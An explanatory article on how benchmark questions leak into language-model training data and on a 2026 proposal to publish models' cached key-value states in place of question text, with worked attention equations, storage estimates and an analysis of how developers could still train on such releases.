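# Benchmark datasets that models can be tested on but not trained on

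## How test questions enter training data, and how a language model reads a prompt

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. An item usually pairs a question with a reference answer. For instance, GSM8K contains about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks, each with a reference program. Because every model is tested on the same items, anyone can repeat a published result and compare scores from different years.

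The comparison only works if the model has not seen the items before. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and most benchmarks are on the web as plaintext, or ordinary readable text. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may do well because it remembers the item, and the score alone is not enough to tell whether this happened. Several groups have proposed publishing test sets in a form that a model can still be tested on but gains little or nothing from training on. Their proposals include releasing a model's internal state in place of the question, altering the text, hiding the answers and encrypting the files. Judging these proposals requires knowing how items leak and how a model processes text during training and when it answers.

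### Scraping, copying and synthetic data

Test questions enter training data most directly through scraping. A developer's crawler collects web pages in bulk, and a page of test questions looks much like any other page. Some test material is in the training data before the test exists. *Gaperon* (2025), the technical report on a suite of English-French models, points to tests that ask a model to continue a passage. The test makers took the passages from open sources such as WikiHow, and web crawls probably contain many of the same pages.

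Test items also spread through copies. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how a new benchmark soon turns up in code repositories, discussion forums and datasets built partly from older ones. A developer who blocks the original can still train on a copy. One documented case is Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data, so outsiders can search it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, in the data for the model's reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers. The Olmo team had reported a ZebraLogic score for that model and has since corrected the error.

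Test questions are hardest to keep out of training data when they come through other models. Developers now train on text written by models, and if one of those models had seen a test, its output can include material from that test. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists what may remain after a developer deletes every exact copy: paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussion records, synthetic data, and samples from distillation, in which one model trains on the outputs of another.

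Developers filter their data, usually by searching for strings that a training text shares with a test item, such as a run of 13 words or 50 characters, and removing the matches. Spiesberger and colleagues tried filters of this kind on semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same task as a test item in different words. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs they had confirmed. The Olmo 3 data contained at least one semantic duplicate for every task in MBPP, a set of beginners' Python problems, and for 76% of the competition problems they took from the CodeForces site. A language model judged most of the pairs, but on a hand-labelled sample it wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates.

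### What exposure does to scores

One way to measure the effect is to write a new version of the test and compare scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a private set of problems that match GSM8K in style, number of steps and size of answer. Crowdworkers shown four GSM8K problems and one new one identified the new one 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. A model that relied only on arithmetic skill should do about equally well on both sets, yet the Mistral and Phi models of the time did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The largest drop was 13% in an early version of the paper, which used 1,250 problems, and 8% in the latest version, which uses 1,205. Al-Lawati and colleagues still cite the 13% figure. The strongest models of 2024 scored almost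 the same on both sets.

Memorization explained only part of those drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K text tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, one of the models with the most inflated scores, assigned the text a rather low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it picked up GSM8K's chains of reasoning from synthetic training data that didn't include the problems themselves. The Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8K items, yet their scores were hardly inflated.

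By 2026 there was evidence that the strongest models had been exposed to test questions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the repair, writes a change, and succeeds if the changed code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI built this version in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task over 15 turns, varying its approach. All three, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced the original human repair or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. In one case Gemini reproduced both when given only the task's identifier.

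Memorization and faulty grading made each other worse here. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Often the hidden tests required something that the bug report never mentioned. One task in the web framework Django requires a parameter named `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI does not estimate how many points such recall added across the whole test, so the case is better evidence of exposure than of its effect on scores. The company recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation too some months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that about 30% of the tasks were broken, a construction problem unrelated to leakage.

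In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (November 2026) examined four base models, meaning models straight out of pre-training on a general corpus. They showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. A base model will normally continue with more questions in the same format. Some of these questions were other items from the same test, in test order, with the correct answers, and in one instance with a typing error from the original. Qin and colleagues counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched. They then recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

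| Base model | HumanEval items recited | GSM8K items recited | Average score | Average with recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last on the corrected average. According to Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), the company released the weights from the end of pre-training, before any later tuning, so the leak was in the pre-training data. The corrected average may be too low, since a model might have solved some of the recited items unaided, or too high, since it misses any item that the model had learned but did not recite.

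Hidden grading tests can leak as well. Qin and colleagues ran Kimi K3.1 Pro on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for agents that work in a command line. On 14.3% of the tasks, an automatic judge found that the model's output included rules that exist only in the hidden tests. The figure for its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 1.6%.

Finished models differ in many ways besides their exposure to test questions, so isolating the effect of exposure requires a controlled experiment. Spiesberger and colleagues took MuSR's 250 murder mysteries, wrote reworked versions of half of them, and mixed 500 of these into 9,500 ordinary training examples. Three small models trained on the mixture scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half of the mysteries than the same models did after clean training. For Olmo 3, part of this difference arose because its score fell in the clean run.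 Reworked ZebraLogic puzzles produced no such gain. Leaking reworded versions of some of a benchmark's questions can therefore inflate scores on the rest, but not for every benchmark.

### Tokens, attention and the cache

A model changes when it is trained on a test item but not when it answers one. The proposals for protected test sets try to exploit this difference, and understanding how requires some knowledge of the Transformer, the design behind most current language models.

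Software might split the question "Capital of Peru?" into four tokens, the units of text that a model handles: *Capital*, *of*, *Peru* and *?*. The correct next token is *Lima*. The model starts with one vector, a list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which replaces every vector with a new one. The vector at position $t$ after layer $l$ is the hidden state $h_t^{(l)}$. Before the first layer, the vector for *Peru* depends only on that token and perhaps its position. In later layers, it also carries information about the tokens before it, because an operation called attention moves information between positions.

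For attention, a layer multiplies each incoming hidden state by three matrices of learned weights, which gives every position a query, a key and a value:

$$q_t = h_t W_Q, \qquad k_t = h_t W_K, \qquad v_t = h_t W_V$$

The layer compares the query at position $t$ with the key at each position $s$ up to and including $t$. It turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values:

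$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key vector. At *?*, the layer compares $q_4$ with $k_1$ to $k_4$. If the weights were 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, the output $o_4$ would consist mostly of the value vector for *Peru*. A small network then processes each position separately and passes the result to the next layer. Real layers run several sets of queries, keys and values in parallel, each called a head.

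No position draws on a later one: *of* can use *Capital* but not *Peru*. This restriction makes training efficient. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at each position into a probability for every token that could come next. Given the question together with its answer, the software can check four predictions in a single pass. The state at *Capital* should predict *of*, the state at *of* should predict *Peru*, the state at *Peru* should predict the question mark, and the state at the question mark should predict *Lima*. The next-token loss adds up the errors:

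$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{4} \log P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

If the model gives *Lima* a probability of 0.25, that position contributes about 1.39 to the loss; at 0.9 it contributes about 0.11. Training adjusts the weights, including $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to reduce the loss. Since the loss covers the question as well as the answer, a model that trains on a test often enough learns to write out the questions too, as ERNIE did. Some fine-tuning counts only the loss on the answer, but Al-Lawati and colleagues note that the model still has to process the whole question to predict the answer.

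Inference means running the trained model with its weights unchanged. The model reads the same four tokens and predicts *Lima* from the final state at *?*. To continue, it processes *Lima* through the layers, each of which compares the new token's query with the keys of all five positions. The keys and values of the first four positions stay the same because they don't depend on later tokens. The software therefore stores them in the KV cache when it first reads the prompt, instead of recomputing them for each new token. In this example, the cache starts with four keys and four values per layer and head, and each new token adds one of each.

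Once the cache exists, the model no longer needs the words of the question or the hidden states at *Capital*, *of* and *Peru*. To produce *Lima*, it needs the cache and the hidden state of the question mark as it enters the last layer, which it uses to compute that layer's query. With these, a model can answer a question whose text it never receives. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing these stored vectors in place of the question.

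### Accidental contamination and deliberate training on a test

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, imitated both accidental contamination and deliberate cheating. For accidental contamination, they mixed the test items with 20,000 unrelated examples and trained models on the mixture once, as might happen through negligence in pre-training. For cheating, they trained models on the test items alone, three times. Accuracy on the test rose in the vast majority of cases, while results on a check of general abilities stayed stable, so a developer can cheat without ruining the model.

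Accidental and deliberate contamination call for different defences. A developer who contaminates a model by accident runs a standard pipeline over whatever the crawler collected, so a test set is safe if the pipeline can't read it or if it lacks the answers. Encrypting the file is enough here, even with the password printed next to it. It doesn't stop a developer who is set on getting a high score, because they have the engineers and time to decode the file, write their own training code for it, or pay people to answer the questions.

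No release format can prevent benchmaxxing, which is Qin and colleagues' word for optimising toward a benchmark without its test items, for example by generating thousands of similar problems. Developers need only a good idea of what the test looks like. A finished model's behaviour usually does not show what its developer intended. ERNIE recited test items in their original order, which suggests that its corpus contained whole test files but does not show whether anyone included them knowingly.

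A published test set that resists contamination has to meet two requirements. First, a model should answer the protected question about the same way it would answer the plain one, and models from different developers should all be able to use the test set so that their results can be compared. Second, training on the file should not make a model better at the test, at least when the file got into the training data by accident and ideally also when somebody put it there on purpose.

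## Publishing a model's cached state instead of the question text

In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Al-Lawati and colleagues propose that benchmark makers run each question through an existing model once, save what the model stores in its cache, and publish that instead of the words. Anyone could then download the test and run it as often as they liked without sending their model to a trusted examiner, and nobody would have to replace the questions every few months. The paper's main text reports no experiments. Al-Lawati and colleagues did not encode a benchmark, train a model on the result or compare scores on the two forms. Each step of their argument relies on other groups' findings, some of which are less applicable than Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest.

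### Definition and requirements

Al-Lawati and colleagues call such a release a contamination-resistant dataset, or CRD. Let $D$ be a benchmark, $M$ a model, and $\varphi$ the transformation that turns the benchmark into its published form. They count $\varphi(D)$ as contamination-resistant with respect to $M$ if $M$ can still do the task when it receives $\varphi(D)$ and training on $\varphi(D)$ does not improve its "generalized performance". The second condition is loose, because a file would meet it even if the model memorized every answer and gained no general ability, which would make the model's benchmark score worthless. The stricter reading, that training on $\varphi(D)$ should not raise the model's score on $D$, fits the paper's purpose.

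A CRD should also have three properties. Irreversibility means that recovering the plaintext would take a realistic attacker too much computation or money to be practical. The protection needed depends on the data, so a benchmark built from users' private messages needs more than a set of algebra problems does. Equivalence means that the model answers the encoded questions much as it would answer the originals, or $M(\varphi(D)) \approx M(D)$. Interoperability means that for any other model $M_1$, someone who has $\varphi(D)$ can derive a version $\varphi_1(D)$ that $M_1$ can use and that keeps the first two properties.

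These requirements conflict. To get the right answer to an arithmetic problem, a model needs every number in it, so an encoding that satisfies equivalence has to preserve all of them. Irreversibility requires that nobody can turn that information back into words, while interoperability requires that other people can convert it for use in their own models. Al-Lawati and colleagues reply that a model's internal states lose detail, so many different texts end up with similar states. That loss helps hide a question's wording, but it can't hide the details that change the answer.

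### Curation, discovery and evaluation

A CRD goes through three stages. In the first, curation, the benchmark maker chooses one or more anchor models, whose internal states will encode the questions. The maker feeds each question to the anchor and saves the part of its state that inference requires. The maker then releases these states, a description of the dataset, and the reference answers in plaintext.

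An evaluator who wants to test another model, the target, carries out discovery. The target can't use the anchor's vectors directly because each model arranges its internal states in its own way, so the evaluator first has to find a translation between the two. In the version that Al-Lawati and colleagues recommend for the near term, the evaluator computes the translation from the weights of the two models and never needs the questions. The accuracy of such translations is a separate problem. If one works, the evaluator can reuse it for every later benchmark with the same anchor, so Al-Lawati and colleagues want the field to agree on a small set of standard anchors from widely used model families.

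During evaluation, the target model loads the translated states and writes its answer as ordinary text. Scoring software then compares this text with the published answer, either by checking for an exact match or by measuring similarity in meaning.

### Why the cache is enough to produce an answer

The scheme relies on a difference between training and inference. Standard training code needs every token of the question to compute the next-token loss, but a model that has already processed the question can continue from its cache and one hidden state.

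Suppose that the question has $n$ tokens and the model has $L$ layers. The curator saves the key $k_s^{(l)}$ and the value $v_s^{(l)}$ for every position $s$ and every layer $l$. The curator also saves one hidden state, $h_n^{(L-1)}$, which belongs to the last token of the question as it enters the last layer. From this state, a model can compute the only query it still lacks and use it to average the stored values:

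$$q_n^{(L)} = h_n^{(L-1)} W_Q^{(L)}, \qquad o_n^{(L)} = \sum_{s=1}^{n} a_{n,s}^{(L)}\, v_s^{(L)}$$

The model computes the attention weights $a_{n,s}^{(L)}$ by comparing this query with the last layer's stored keys. The rest of the layer turns $o_n^{(L)}$ and $h_n^{(L-1)}$ into $h_n^{(L)}$, which the model uses to predict the next token. For "Capital of Peru?", $n$ is 4 and the first answer token is *Lima*.

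To find the second answer token, the model starts from *Lima*, which it knows because it has just written it. It sends that token's starting vector, $h_{n+1}^{(0)}$, through all the layers, and each layer averages the stored values together with the new one:

$$o_{n+1}^{(l)} = \sum_{s=1}^{n} a_{n+1,s}^{(l)}\, v_s^{(l)} + a_{n+1,n+1}^{(l)}\, v_{n+1}^{(l)}$$

The sum covers the question, and all its keys and values are in the published cache. The last term is the new token's own contribution. The result leads to $h_{n+1}^{(l)}$, which is the input to the next layer, and the state after the last layer predicts the second answer token. Later tokens follow in the same way. The first answer token needed only the last layer's keys and values, but the second needs those of every layer. The model couldn't rebuild a missing layer, because that would take the question's hidden states, which the curator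 has withheld. The release for one question is therefore

$$\left\langle \left\{K_{1:n}^{(l)},\, V_{1:n}^{(l)}\right\}_{l=1}^{L},\; h_n^{(L-1)},\; Y \right\rangle$$

where $K_{1:n}^{(l)}$ and $V_{1:n}^{(l)}$ are the stored keys and values of layer $l$, and $Y$ is the answer in plaintext. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, the file for "Capital of Peru?" would hold about a million numbers for the cache, another 4,096 for the hidden state, and the word *Lima*. Al-Lawati and colleagues conclude that nobody can pre-train or fine-tune on such a file. This is true of standard training code, which expects tokens, but it is less obvious for code that somebody writes to start from a cache.

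The derivation also shows a weakness in tests with one-letter answers. By the time the curator saves $h_n^{(L-1)}$, the anchor model has run all but one of the layers it uses to choose the first answer token. A target model that starts from a translation of this state and only has to write A, B, C or D does very little of the computation. The curator could avoid this by ending every question with the same public token, such as the colon in "Answer:", and leaving that token out of the cache. The target would then process the colon through all its layers while attending to the stored question, and the release would need no hidden state. The target would also do more of the computation if it could write out its reasoning before answering.

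### How large the files are

A cache takes up far more space than the text it came from. *Tail-Optimized Caching for LLM Inference* (2025) works out the size for Vicuna-7B, a chat model with the same dimensions as Llama-2-7B. There are two vectors, a key and a value, for each of 32 layers and 32 heads. Each vector has 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes at 16-bit precision:

$$2 \times 32 \times 32 \times 128 \times 2 = 524{,}288 \text{ bytes per token}$$

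The cache takes up about half a megabyte per token, or roughly 50 GB for 100,000 tokens, the figure Al-Lawati and colleagues also give. The extra hidden state adds only 8 kilobytes per question.

They then argue that compression makes the size manageable. They cite PyramidKV, a method that discards most of the cache, for the finding that 12% of the entries are enough to maintain performance and that keeping just 0.7% has "only a subtle effect". They add that a curator could drop entries for formatting and boilerplate, and arrive at 350 MB for 100,000 tokens. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, they estimate 3.7 GB. Their ICML slides print the 350 MB figure next to the 12% claim, but 350 MB is exactly 0.7% of 50 GB, while 12% is 6 GB. Reducing 6 GB to 350 MB would mean discarding 94% of the remaining entries or storing each number in less than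 one bit.

The MMLU estimate of 3.7 GB also fits 0.7% of the cache better than 12%. The test has 14,042 questions averaging 36.6 words, according to *Open-LLM-Leaderboard* (2024). At 0.7%, each token takes up 3,500 bytes, so 3.7 GB would hold about 75 tokens per question, a plausible length for a question with its answer options. At 12%, it would hold only about four.

| Share of the cache kept | Size for 100,000 tokens | Size for MMLU at 75 tokens per question |
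|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 GB | 527 GB |
| 12% | 6 GB | 63 GB |
| 0.7% | 350 MB | 3.7 GB |

The storage estimates assume the harsher level of compression, which lowers scores substantially. In *PyramidKV*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested their method on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks. They kept a fixed average number of entries per layer, with more in the lower layers than in the upper ones. At the 0.7% setting, which corresponds to 64 entries, the average score fell from 41.46 to 34.76 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and from 46.55 to 42.01 for the 70-billion one. On Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers, the smaller model's score dropped by half. Cai and colleagues recommend this setting when memory is very limited, and claim only that their method outperforms its rivals there.

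The paper's 12% figure also needs correcting. It refers to 2,048 entries, which is 32 times as many as 64 and would be about 22% on the same scale. In the paper's table of memory use, for a prompt of 8,192 tokens, 2,048 entries are 25% of the cache and 1,024 are 12.5%. The practical conclusion still holds for long documents, since none of the six tasks in that table lost more than 1.5 points with 1,024 entries.

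Later methods do not make 0.7% safe either. The method in *DynamicKV* (2025) preserved 78% to 90% of the original LongBench accuracy with 1.7% of the cache, depending on the model, and came close to full accuracy with 6.9%. The results in *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (2025) are less encouraging. With 20% of the cache, an existing method lost 10.6% on average and the paper's own method lost 5.1%.

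All these results come from long prompts, but exam questions are short. A long document contains many passages irrelevant to the question, and compression saves space by discarding them. A 75-token question has little to discard, and keeping 0.7% of it would leave half a token. PyramidKV as published can't go that low, because it always keeps the last eight tokens of the prompt in every layer. Those eight tokens are 11% of a 75-token question, and storing them alone would take 59 GB for MMLU.

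In *Semantic Integrity Matters*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how compression affects accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. When PyramidKV kept 10% of the cache, accuracy stayed at 68.8% on MMLU but fell from 79.5% to 48.3% on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. Those GSM8K prompts included eight solved examples. With only one solved example, average accuracy across the compression methods fell from 71.5% to 4.5%. Liu and colleagues suggest that several examples provide redundancy, so losing parts of some does less harm, and that on MMLU the model draws mainly on knowledge in its weights. A CRD with one question per file and no solved examples would have even less redundancy than the one-example prompts.

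Dropping boilerplate is also risky. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on prompts with several instructions. Compression affected some instructions much more than others, and the models ignored some completely. If a model ignored an instruction to round to two decimals, it would give a wrong answer to a question it could solve.

A better way to save space is to choose an anchor model with a small cache and keep all of it. In grouped-query attention (GQA), several query heads share one set of keys and values. This lets Llama-3-70B store 4,096 bytes per token per layer instead of 32,768, according to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026). Across all 80 layers, it needs less space per token than Llama-2-7B, a model a tenth its size. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model covered in *Minima-KV* (2026),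 needs 65,536 bytes per token, an eighth of the Llama-2-7B figure. At that rate, all of MMLU would take about 70 GB without compression, and a test of 500 questions about 2.5 GB. Storing the numbers at 8 bits would halve both. The true totals would be somewhat higher because three quarters of this model's layers keep a different kind of memory, which the curator would also have to publish. Files of this size would still be inconvenient but manageable, so the curator doesn't need to rely on the 0.7% figure, and using it would damage the test.

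### Fixed prompts and closed models

An evaluator who has only the cache cannot put anything in front of the question. Above the first layer, each key and value depends on all earlier tokens, so a question that follows an instruction or a solved example has a different cache from the same question alone. The evaluator could compute a separate cache for the instruction and place it first. The answer tokens would then attend to both, but the question's vectors would still have been computed without the instruction. The positions would also be wrong, since most models encode each token's position in its key.

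Scores depend heavily on what comes before the question. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the same model scored 29.0% on GSM8K without solved examples and 79.5% with them. Developers normally choose the system prompt and examples that suit their model. With a CRD, the curator chooses them for everyone, and the encoding also includes the anchor's format for marking the start and end of a user's message. A target model that uses different markers may do worse for reasons unrelated to its ability.

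Adding text after the question doesn't cause this problem. The evaluator can append "Explain your reasoning, then give a number", and the model will process these tokens normally while attending to the cache. Some instructions can therefore move to the end, but anyone with the file can just as easily append a request to repeat the question.

Closed models are harder to test this way because their providers' interfaces accept text, images and other ordinary inputs but don't let customers load a cache. For this reason, Liu and colleagues limited their method to open-weight models and models that users host themselves. Before anyone could test a closed model on a CRD, its provider would have to build a way to load outside caches, and someone with access to the weights would have to compute the translation from the anchor. Independent researchers can now run a plaintext benchmark on a commercial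 model without asking permission, but they would need the provider's cooperation to run a CRD. Al-Lawati and colleagues object to private benchmarks partly because such benchmarks create a gatekeeper, but their own scheme would give that role to the developer of any closed model being tested.

### Which benchmarks fit

The format suits tests in which the whole input exists before the model writes anything. Al-Lawati and colleagues name question answering, classification, image captioning, programming problems and summarization as suitable tasks. Their list of compatible benchmarks includes MMLU, HumanEval and CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with summaries.

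The plaintext answers make some of these a poorer fit than others. If $Y$ is the letter C, it reveals almost nothing about the question. HumanEval's reference answers are short working programs, and a reader can usually tell from them what the task was. A summary reveals the article's main content. The answers are also the only part of the release that a crawler can collect as normal text. Leaving them out would solve that problem, but evaluators could no longer score their own runs.

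Free-form answers would also be hard to grade, because the grader, often a person or another model, needs to know the question. With a CRD, the grader would have only the reference answer, which is enough to check a number or a name but not an essay.

The method works poorly for conversations because the second turn follows the model's own first reply, which the curator cannot know in advance. The curator could publish each turn as a separate item with a scripted history, but this would no longer test whether a model can handle the consequences of what it said earlier. Agentic tests, in which a model takes actions and sees the results, have the same problem at every step. In WebShop, for example, the model searches an online shop, and the pages it sees depend on its searches. The environment has to produce those pages in plaintext during the test, so a cache could hide at most the opening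 instruction. Al-Lawati and colleagues accept that such tests would need careful adaptation, and suggest that the method may suit only parts of them. The method would therefore give little protection to tests like Terminal-Bench, where Qin and colleagues found that rules from the hidden grading tests had leaked.

Encoding a benchmark that is already public doesn't protect it either. The storage estimates use MMLU as an example, but its questions have been on the web for years. If equivalence holds, a model that has memorized them will also recall the answers from the encoded version. A CRD can protect only questions that nobody has published in readable form, so benchmark makers would have to write new ones and keep the originals secret.

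### Auditing a test that readers cannot inspect

Keeping the questions secret also hides mistakes in the benchmark. OpenAI's engineers found the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified by reading them, and outsiders could check their examples. With a CRD, only the curator could read the questions. A user would see that a model failed question 212, but not whether the question was ambiguous or the reference answer was wrong.

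Al-Lawati and colleagues recognize that this opacity makes releases hard to trust, and propose that each one come with checks that others can reproduce. In one check, a paired evaluation, the anchor model answers both the plaintext and the encoded questions. With a full cache, its answers should agree almost perfectly, since loading the cache resumes a computation that the curator had paused. If they don't, the file is damaged or was compressed too much. Because this check covers only the anchor model, they also suggest calibration checks across model families and statistical comparisons of the models' outputs. These comparisons should go question by question, because a target model could have the same average score on both versions and still get different questions right, which would mean that the translation has changed the test.

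All these checks require access to the plaintext. If the curator runs them, users have to take the results on trust. If an outside auditor runs them, the scheme again depends on a trusted third party, though only once per release and not for every model. Al-Lawati and colleagues also suggest backtesting, which means encoding existing benchmarks and comparing scores on the encoded and original versions. Anyone could do this because the old questions are public. It would show how well the method works in general, but not whether a particular new test is any good.

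A curator could give users more direct evidence by disclosing a random sample of the questions after release. If the anchor model is open, anyone could run the disclosed questions through it, compare the resulting cache with the published one, and judge whether the questions are clear and the answers correct. The disclosed questions could no longer be used for testing, so the curator would have to write more questions than the test needs.

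That check depends on access to the anchor's weights. For sensitive data, Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest keeping those weights private and having their owner offer encoding as a service. This would make the text harder to recover, but outsiders would have to rely on the owner to recompute a cache or to derive a translation to a new target model from the two models' weights.

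## Whether a model can still be trained on the published states

Standard training code can't use a CRD, but a developer can write a different training loop that does, because the file contains everything needed to train a model on the answers.

### What the missing question text prevents

The loss for "Capital of Peru?" has four terms, but a trainer who has only the file can compute just the one for *Lima*, because the file doesn't include the question's tokens. A model trained on the file is therefore not trained to write out the questions, which ERNIE had learned to do.

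The missing text also rules out training that changes how the model processes the question. *SUN* (2026), a paper on running several fine-tuned models together, describes one such method, prefill-only tuning. Prefill is the stage in which a model processes the prompt and fills its cache. The method freezes the weights that generate the answer and trains a separate copy that processes the prompt, passing the error on the answer back through the cache into this copy. Its accuracy is comparable to that of full fine-tuning. The trainer needs the prompt's tokens to recompute the cache as the weights change, but in a CRD the keys and values are fixed numbers, and the trainer has no access to the computation that produced them.

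Accidental contamination is unlikely too. A pipeline built for text would have no step that loads arrays of 16-bit numbers into a model's attention layers. It could still collect the answers and the datacard, the description that accompanies each release. Al-Lawati and colleagues want the datacard to include some sample questions in plaintext, to help evaluators translate the file. There would probably be far fewer samples than the 500 reworded mysteries that Spiesberger and colleagues used to raise scores on MuSR.

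### Training on the answers alone

Fine-tuning on the answer alone still requires a processed question, but the curator has already processed it and stored the result in the cache. Al-Lawati and colleagues consider it safe to publish the answers in plaintext because a model without the input can't connect an answer to its question. However, the cache is that input in another form, and the release pairs each cache with its answer.

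A trainer can load the cache, hold it constant and minimize the error on the answer tokens. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the stored keys and values, $y_1, \dots, y_m$ the tokens of the answer, and $\theta$ the model's weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P_\theta\!\left(y_j \mid \mathcal{C},\, h_n^{(L-1)},\, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}\right)$$

The position paper does not discuss this loss, but it follows from the release format. The attention equations determine which weights this loss can change.

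Suppose the answer is the letter B and the model predicts it directly from the released hidden state. Gradients then reach only the last layer and the output head, the matrix that turns the final hidden state into a score for every token. Within the last layer, they don't reach $W_K$ and $W_V$, because the file already contains the key and value at position $n$. The lower layers aren't run, so they don't change either.

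The trainer can also train the other layers by inserting a few tokens, such as "Answer:", before the letter. These tokens pass through all the layers, so the error on B flows back through the whole model. In a longer answer, every token after the first has the same effect. The trainer could also let the model write its reasoning over the cache and reward it when its final answer matches the published one.

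| Weights | Letter predicted from the released hidden state | Letter predicted after "Answer:" | Ordinary fine-tuning on the plaintext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output head | Change | Change | Change |
| Last layer: $W_Q$ and everything after attention | Change | Change | Change |
| Last layer: $W_K$, $W_V$ | Fixed | Change through the new tokens only | Change |
| All matrices in the lower layers | Fixed | Change through the new tokens only | Change |
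| Starting vectors of the question's tokens | Fixed | Fixed, unless a token recurs in the new text | Change |

A model can still learn a lot when the keys and values are fixed. In the Peru example, training can adjust $W_Q$ so that the query at the colon matches the stored key for *Peru* more closely. It can also adjust the matrices after attention so that the stored value for *Peru* leads the model to predict *Lima*.

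Training only the output head could be enough to memorize a short test. With Llama-2-7B as both anchor and target, each question in a 500-question test produces a final hidden state of 4,096 numbers. If those 500 vectors are linearly independent, as they very likely would be for different questions, some setting of the output head gives every question its reference letter, because the trainer can adjust 4,096 numbers for each letter and has only 500 conditions to satisfy. The layers below are unchanged, so the model would compute the same vector from the plaintext question in the same prompt format and give the memorized letter. This guarantee comes from linear algebra, not an experiment, and it does not extend to a test as large as MMLU, for which a trainer would probably have to update the deeper layers as well.

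### Published methods that train on cached states

Researchers have trained models on cached states since at least 2019. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer-XL*, split long texts into segments and let the model use the hidden states of the previous segment while it trained on the next one:

$$\tilde h_{\tau+1}^{(l-1)} = \left[\,\mathrm{SG}\!\left(h_{\tau}^{(l-1)}\right) \circ h_{\tau+1}^{(l-1)}\,\right]$$

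Here $\tau$ numbers the segments, $\circ$ joins the two sequences end to end, and SG (stop-gradient) means that training treats the earlier states as constants. The model learned to use information from the earlier segment even though no gradient flowed into that segment. This setup differs from a CRD in two ways. Dai and colleagues stored hidden states and computed the keys and values from them with the current weights, so $W_K$ and $W_V$ could still learn from the old positions. Their model had also trained on the earlier segment as ordinary text.

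*PrefillShare* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a closer precedent. Its goal was to let several specialized models share one cache, so that a server processes a long prompt only once. For each training example, the original model produces a cache from the prompt. The trainer holds this cache constant while a second copy of the model learns to write the answer from it. The loss has the same form as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}$, but without a released hidden state. Woo, Kim and colleagues used an existing fine-tuning framework, LMFlow, so this kind of training does not require a new system.

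Training on the fixed cache worked as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Woo and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 40,000 mathematics examples, and its GSM8K score rose from 25.9% to 71.4%, compared with 71.3% after full fine-tuning. After training on programming examples, it scored 48.8% on HumanEval, compared with 48.2% after full fine-tuning. The 70-billion-parameter version gave similar results. Woo and colleagues had the prompts and computed the caches themselves, but the trained copy used only the caches and the answers, which are the parts that a CRD makes public. The answers in their training data were mostly much longer than one letter, so the model could learn more from each example than from a multiple-choice item.

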